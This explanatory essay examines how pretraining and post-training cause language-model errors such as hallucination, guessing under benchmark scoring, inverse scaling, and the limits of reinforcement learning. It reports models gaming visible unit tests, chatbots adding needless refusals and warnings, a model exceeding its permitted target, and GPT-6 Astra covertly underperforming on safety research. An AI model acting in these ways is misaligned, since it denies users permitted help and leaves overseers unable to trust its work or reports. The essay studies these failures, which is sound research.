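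Models can also repeat common human mistakes when the prompt contains none. TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) consists of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds (they pass through your digestive system). The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The researchers kept some questions partly because GPT-3 got them wrong, which lowered its score, but larger models also did worse in other model families. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), post-training has since reduced such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

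Models also correct things that they should leave alone. Besides replacing "owl" with "own", GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that people had "chanted for security reasons" as one about names they had "changed". McCoy and colleagues relate this to a 2023 experiment in which models had to repeat a sentence containing a typo and often fixed it. The same objective can explain both these corrections and Codex's bugs, though the two look like opposites. One strange word in a polished sentence is probably a slip, so the most likely version of the sentence has the expected word instead. But several buggy functions are evidence that the author writes buggy code, so the next function is likely to have bugs too.

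The wording of the instructions can influence an answer. One message, encoded in a shift cipher with a shift of 2, read "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time." GPT-4 instead decoded it as a sentence about a "decryption" that had been "engineered by the programming language." These words fit a prompt about ciphers, but they are less common than the correct ones, so a general bias toward common text cannot explain them.

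A model's earlier text becomes part of the prompt for what it writes next. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often began with a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. The models missed these errors while continuing the answer, but when the researchers asked about the claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

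### Why imitation leads to guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that pretraining would produce such confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their simplest case concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains a million birthday statements, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample that occurs only once is a good estimate of how much of the next sample will be new. So about a fifth of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. If the model imitates the text faithfully, it will state birthdays for such people about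 as often as writers do, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements that occur only once, N is the number of statements, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, we should expect base models to get at least 20 per cent wrong. The guarantee itself is weaker for small samples. With a million statements and no miscalibration it is about 8 per cent, and with 100 million it is about 18 per cent.

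Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The newer paper also has a more general theorem, which compares writing statements with judging them. Take a mixture of true statements from the text and an equal number of random false ones. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then

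model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of possible true statements.

The judge may accept a false statement, in which case the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. The judge may also reject true statements that people do write. A calibrated model must still write statements below the threshold about as often as people do, so if false statements far outnumber true ones, much of what it writes below the threshold will be false. The model therefore makes few errors when the judgment is easy, such as whether a word is spelled correctly, and many when it involves birthdays that can't be learned.

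Both arguments require a calibrated model. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be useless at predicting text. In this theorem, δ is the difference between how often the training text and the model's output contain statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. If δ were large, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should keep it small. Neither theorem depends on predicting one token at a time, so a model trained in another way to match the probabilities of text would face the same problem.

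### Why grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests do little to reward this. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it leaves the others blank, but guessing raises its average score to 70 and produces an average of 30 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would instead lower the average score to 40. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t. For example, a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of nine points.

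Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect of this scoring. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

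They also tried a precaution with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they differed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment supports the claim that common tests favour guessing, but it does not measure how much of current models' guessing comes from developers trying to do well on these tests.

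### How often current models guess

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly.

The rates still vary widely. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the two lowest belong to Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, with 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In October 2026 the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 11 per cent for Carbon at high effort and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Pretraining therefore does not make frequent guessing unavoidable, though a model with a low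 rate may also decline questions it could have answered.

The rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. Imagine two models that each receive 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 8 |
| Declined | 10 | 72 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 10% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 11% | 29% |
| Correct minus wrong | 70 | 12 |

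Model B has a much lower hallucination rate, but users have more reason to doubt the answers it does give. A model that knows little can still have a low rate. For example, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's results, at 8 per cent.

The last row of the table corresponds to the firm's net score, which runs from −100 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models tested had a positive score, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was answering 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so its score would be 58 even if it guessed wrong on all the rest.

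Other measures give very different figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2 per cent within hours. OpenAI also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent at the same time, and said the corrections gave better estimates. The 2 per cent and 59 per cent figures need not contradict each other if they come from different questions and count errors differently.

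Guessing is easier to recognise when the subject of a question doesn't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up microbial species and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models invented information in about a third of cases, ranging from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. The larger GPT-5 did so in 2.5 per cent of cases, slightly more often than GPT-5-nano, so avoiding invented answers depends on more than model size.

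### Tests that the model should not use

For a text predictor, everything in the prompt is evidence about what comes next, including material that the user added for another reason or told the model not to use. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) studied this in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, using 148 difficult programming tasks and the unit tests that determined whether a solution was correct. They showed models none, about half or all of the tests, and in some prompts told them not to use the tests to write their code.

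| First attempts that passed every test (%) | No tests | All tests | All tests, "must not use" | Half the tests | Half, "must not use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| OpenCoder | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |

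The models succeeded about twice as often when they could see the tests, and almost as often when they were also told not to use them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the models routinely ignore this instruction.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The task descriptions were short, and the tests revealed details that the descriptions left out, such as what a function should return in an unusual case. A human programmer who had read the tests would also find it hard to ignore them when writing code. The results with half the tests fit this explanation, because those programs also had to pass tests that the model had not seen, so hard-coding the visible answers would not have been enough.

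At least three models changed their programs in response to the instruction not to use the tests, although their success rates stayed about the same. With that instruction, the similarity of Phi-4's code to the code it had written without tests rose from 50 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ministral's and Qwen2.5-Coder's code changed in the same direction, while GPT-5-nano's hardly changed.

The researchers attribute the models' behaviour to pretraining, which rewards the use of any helpful cue. This is plausible, but they tested no base models, and reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests could teach the same habit. They also cite reports that Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed to work more generally. Those are clearer cases of exploiting a cue, since the user wanted a working program and got one that only looked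 correct. All five models in the study were small, so the results do not show how well the leading models of late 2026 would obey such an instruction.

### Why difficulty widens the gap

In the "owl" example, the preference for "own" matters only because the model is unsure of the decoding. The model is usually less sure on a harder task, so the more common answer has more influence. The results for o1 fit this account, because the difference between shifts of 12 and 13 appeared only when the sentences were less likely.

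Errors compound over long tasks, which further widens the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely outputs. Suppose a model decodes each word correctly 99 per cent of the time in a likely sentence and 95 per cent of the time in an unlikely one, with independent errors. For five-word sentences, the chance of a perfect answer is 95 per cent for the likely sentence and 77 per cent for the unlikely one. For 20-word sentences, the chances fall to 82 and 36 per cent, so the gap grows from 18 points to 46.

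Harder tasks also tend to be rarer in the training text. People publish many more examples of simple calculations than of long ones, so a model trains on fewer examples of the tasks where it most needs a reliable method. And users are less likely to notice that an answer is a fluent guess when the question is too hard for them to check it.

But the measured gap does not keep growing as tasks get harder. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher for both likely and unlikely sentences, so the test showed no difference between them. A test can reveal a gap only if it is hard enough to cause mistakes but easy enough for the model to succeed sometimes.

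### When larger models do worse

Making a model larger should reduce failures caused by its small size, but it may worsen failures that occur because the likely text is wrong, since a larger model is better at predicting that text. Researchers call this worsening inverse scaling, and both Codex and the models tested on TruthfulQA showed signs of it.

Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find more examples, and in 2023 they described 11 tasks on which larger models had tended to do worse. One task was to finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word. Asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and given "Absence makes the heart grow", a model should write "heavy", but one that has learned the proverb well will assign a high probability to "fonder". Other tasks contained an easier question that distracted from the real one, or examples that suggested the wrong rule, so preferring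 familiar text was only one of several causes.

Some of these trends later reversed. Jason Wei and colleagues tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as the largest model in the contest. As models grew, performance on six of the tasks fell and then rose. Only four tasks showed a decline over the whole range. A medium-sized model may reproduce the proverb but not follow the instruction reliably, while a larger one can do both.

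Inverse scaling is therefore evidence of a conflict between likely text and the user's request, but not of a permanent limit. The conflict can also exist without inverse scaling. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost all the tasks McCoy and colleagues tested, but it was still more accurate when the task was common or the correct answer was likely text.

### Pretraining, tokens, capacity or later training

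Many of these tasks involve individual letters, but a model reads tokens, which may each contain several letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A model might receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it can't directly see how many Ds there are. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, spelled out the word in its reasoning and correctly counted one. Tokens made the question harder, but the model could overcome this after later training taught it to work through the letters.

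Tokenization cannot explain most of the differences that McCoy and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled at least 99.8 per cent of 1,000 single-token words correctly. To make likely sentences less plausible, the researchers replaced words with others that had the same number of letters and tokens. GPT-4 also did much better at putting a reversed list of words back in order when the result was a sensible sentence, even though this task doesn't require a model to look at letters.

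A limit of capacity is different, because no amount of training can remove it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both, so the model must give the same probabilities each time and will be wrong at least half the time on average. A transformer's context includes the pronoun, so if it made this mistake, the mistake would have another cause. The star-graph experiments show that a model can also have enough capacity for a task and still fail to learn it.

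An ideal test of pretraining's effect would change only how often a task or answer appears in the training text. McCoy and colleagues could only compare tasks that already differed in frequency. They tested chatbots that had been through post-training, and they acknowledge that any system that models the probabilities of text would probably prefer likely answers. Their results are good evidence that the statistics of the training text matter, but much weaker evidence that predicting tokens from left to right causes the chatbots' errors.

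Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show what later training contributed. OpenAI compared the two versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so answers it rated 70 per cent likely to be correct were right about 70 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. The misplaced confidence therefore appeared after pretraining, though the base model's errors could come from what it failed to learn during pretraining.

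## What training after pretraining repairs, and what it does not

Comparing a model before and after post-training, as with the two versions of GPT-4, can serve as an experiment. If a short round of training removes a failure, the model probably had most of the necessary ability already. If the failure remains, the ability may be missing, or the new objective may not penalise the failure either. The results are usually hard to interpret because post-training also supplies new text, and companies publish little about what they used.

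Training after pretraining has reduced some of these failures more than others. Training for reasoning made o1 nearly as good at rare tasks as at common ones, but o1 still showed some preference for likely answers. Post-trained models also still differ widely in how often they guess.

### Three kinds of post-training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This step changed the training text but kept the next-token objective.

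The next two steps, reinforcement learning from human preferences, do change the objective. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, then learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. For each pair of answers it minimised

L = ln(1 + e^(rejected score − preferred score)).

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and training adjusted it so that its answers scored higher. Developers usually add a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to keep the model from drifting too far from an earlier version.

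Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the final answer to a known solution, or runs unit tests on code, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This method is largely responsible for reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

### One token, two reasons to make it likelier

The answer to 17 + 25 × 2 is 67, but people who work from left to right get 84. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who post an answer online write 84 and 20 per cent write 67, and that a base model has learned exactly these probabilities.

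Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give simple update rules for both kinds of training. In words, they are:

- Next-token training: new weights = old weights + η × (direction that makes the text's token likelier)
- Reinforcement learning: new weights = old weights + η × reward × (direction that makes the model's own answer likelier)

Here η is the step size. The table shows the effect of one large step (η = 1) on a model with only one adjustable score for each answer.

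| Probability (%) | 67 | 84 | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| A text contains 67 | 50 | 39 | 10 |
| The model answers 67 and earns 1 | 50 | 39 | 10 |
| A text contains 84 | 14 | 79 | 8 |
| The model answers 84 and earns 0 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

When the token is 67, the two methods make exactly the same change. They differ when it is 84, which next-token training reinforces because somebody wrote it. With many small steps, next-token training therefore leaves 84 at 70 per cent, while reinforcement learning moves the model towards 67 every time. (Many versions also make wrong answers less likely, which speeds this up.)

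Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. If the model wrote the correct answer, 67, once in a million attempts, it would need about a million attempts before it learned anything. The reward also applies to the whole response. If the model writes out ten lines of working and ends with 67, every token in those lines becomes more likely, including those in a pointless detour or in two mistakes that cancelled out.

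### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

InstructGPT was early evidence that a base model could have much more ability than its ordinary answers suggested. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given the examples.

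InstructGPT's additional training used a few tens of thousands of prompts, far too few to teach a model English, history and programming, so pretraining must have supplied most of what it knew. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions to summarise code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in its additional training. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT added made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

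But the comparison measured contractors' preferences. A small model that answers the question will beat a large one that continues it with more questions, even if the large one has learned far more. The test prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, so they may have favoured requests that suited those models. The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the researchers mixed pretraining updates back in.

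### Counting attempts

It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers can add ability, or whether it only brings out what pretraining left in the model. Researchers often study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each one in 5 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second.

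| Pass@k (%) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 40 | 99.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 50 | 50 |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but the base model can reach more of the answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. (For programming and pictures, the "base" models had already been through some post-training.) On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during reinforcement learning, while pass@256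 steadily fell.

A model might reach the right number by luck in hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had similar perplexity to the base model's own, which suggests that the base model might have written them, although this check used only two problems.

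By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Next-token training on better text was therefore the method that most clearly extended what the model could do. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to write such solutions partly through reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't settle where the new ability first came from.

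### Longer and broader training

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. More training alone was not enough in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), where extending a run with the same settings caused a sudden drop in performance on a programming test. The training penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and progress resumed after the researchers reset that copy.

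The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the choice of training problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the training data for their small models. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing how quantities depend on one another, then pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range. It did not raise pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, where the base model was already close to the maximum.

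The same study varied the share of pretraining data that used a second setting for the stories, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was 0.1 per cent or less, later reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to the second setting. At 1 per cent it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining problems in that setting had only two.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that has the component skills also needs examples of combining them before reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations when the model already had the component skills. The trained model's lead over the model it started from then grew as both were given more attempts per problem. When the starting model had instead memorised examples of the combined task, it caught up within 32 attempts.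 But in *Select and Improve* (2026), the component skills were not enough. Reinforcement learning helped models solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if imitation training had included chains of two.

Pass@k may also be too coarse to show what a model learns. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) analysed solutions to Countdown number puzzles by the shape of the calculation. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had in training and could use calculations of unfamiliar shapes. It learned to split a problem into two balanced halves before it learned long one-sided chains of calculation.

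Some of the disagreement comes from where people draw the line between a rare ability and an absent one. Suppose a base model gets each step of a calculation right 80 per cent of the time. It will solve a 10-step problem about once in nine attempts and a 40-step problem about once in 7,500. If reinforcement learning on the shorter problems raises the rate to 95 per cent per step, the model will solve 40-step problems about once in eight attempts. Pass@128 on those problems rises from under 2 per cent to nearly 100. This looks like a new ability, although the base model could already do every step and would have solved the problem with 100,000 attempts.

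### How much pretraining has to cover

Several theorists now describe what a base model contributes by its coverage, the probability it gives to good answers. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' *The Coverage Principle* (2025), coverage fails for an answer if it is at least N times as common in the data as in the model's output. The share of such answers determines how well a user can do by sampling about N answers from the model and keeping the best.

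Average loss is a poor guide to this. One general bound suggests that getting within ε of the best possible success rate takes about

N ≈ e^(D/ε)

attempts, where D is the model's divergence from the data over a whole answer. If a model is 0.01 nats worse than ideal at each token, D is 10 for a 1,000-token answer, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 10⁴³ attempts. Fortunately, actual coverage can be much better. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of an unusual kind that the model gives zero probability. Its loss is infinite, but drawing many answers would fail only once in a thousand questions. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss. In their experiments on graphs, longer problems increased the divergence but not the share of badly covered answers. Coverage could also get worse late in training while the divergence kept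 improving.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu calculate how coverage affects the cost of reinforcement learning. Ignoring logarithms, the number of rewarded attempts needed is about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²,

where α is the base model's chance of giving the right answer, ε is the error rate that training should reach and γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. For a target error of 1 per cent, reducing α from one in a hundred to one in a million makes training about 5,000 times as expensive. If the model is no better than a random guesser, the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With 20 tokens and ten choices for each, only one guess in 10²⁰ is right. A checker that marked every token would reduce the search to about ten tries per token, or 200 in all.

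The theory assumes that each question has a single correct string and that training changes only the model's last layer. Real problems have many correct solutions, and training on one problem can help with another, so the barrier may be lower in practice. It still appeared in the experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). A model first shown the correct derivation of a problem reached about 85 per cent accuracy through reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model, which almost never produced the whole derivation, stalled near 10 per cent.

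A model that starts with good coverage can also lose it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that basic reinforcement learning can make the best answer exponentially rare even while the average reward keeps rising. A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20 per cent, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent is spread over a thousand useless answers with a reward of 0. One average step with a learning rate of η = 1 raises the mean reward from 0.740 to 0.752, but the decent answer gains so much probability that the best one falls from 20 to 19.7 per cent.

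The example depends on partial credit. If answers to a single question are only right or wrong, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so the two must rise together. The proof therefore does not directly explain why pass@256 fell in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, where answers were graded that way. Training the same weights on many problems at once could still make some of them harder to solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theory in which a model also loses variety if it is trained without a penalty for drifting from its starting point, because it ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

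Huang and colleagues recommend strongly penalizing the model for drifting from a reference model, and repeatedly resetting that reference to the latest version of the model. The model then changes only a little between resets but can eventually end up far from where it began. This gives a theoretical reason for the resets that had already helped in longer training runs.

### Mathematics in late 2026

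The experiments on pass@k used models far weaker than today's. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of about 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared the test saturated.

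On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with Claude, according to Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

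No training text contained this proof, so a system that began by predicting tokens can produce more than what people have already written. The model also could not have found the proof by preferring the most common continuation, because the checkers would have rejected it for a single invalid step.

It is much harder to say how much of this success is due to token prediction. OpenAI attributes its model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. People also contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

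Tests without human help better measure what the models can do alone. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems that had known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions came from how ProofCouncil applied the model and how much computation it used, not from any difference in training.

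Unsolved problems are harder still. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wanted a fixed set because companies announce their successes but seldom their failures, costs or human help. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

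All these tests compare finished systems. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and amount of computation, and run the same reinforcement learning on a model that had learned much less from text. The theory suggests that a model starting from random weights would almost never receive a reward in research mathematics, so pretraining was probably indispensable, but we can't infer from this how much of the ability it supplied. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that the same post-training can have different results depending on what pretraining made available, so we can't simply add the two contributions together.

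### New objectives, new mismatches

The objectives used after pretraining are also only substitutes for what users want. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes this mismatch in reinforcement learning from human preferences. A higher score from the reward model does not necessarily mean a better assistant, although developers assume it does. Reward models typically agreed with people's choices on new pairs of answers only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, and the people who ranked the answers were not the ones who would use the model.

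A small error in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one adds a needless safety warning that earns it half a point more. Under the loss given earlier, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the answer with the warning 62 per cent of the time. This bias is mild, but training pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, so it may end up adding the warning to almost every answer. Lambert and Calandra attribute the wordiness, hedging and unnecessary refusals of early chatbots to this kind of over-optimisation. Llama 2's chat version, for example, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Pretraining would not particularly encourage this refusal, so the failure came from the training that followed.

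Rewarding checkable answers doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but a model can satisfy the checker without doing what the user wanted. For example, it can write a program that passes the visible tests and fails on other inputs. Zhang and colleagues reduced such gaming in the word problems they generated by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. They could do this because they had the diagram behind every problem. Nobody has an equivalent for a legal brief or a research plan, so rewarding good steps there would again depend on somebody's judgment.

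Developers can train against a particular kind of misbehaviour once they know about it. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But two months later, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did weaker work on some safety research without saying so, and that this shortfall had grown during reinforcement learning.
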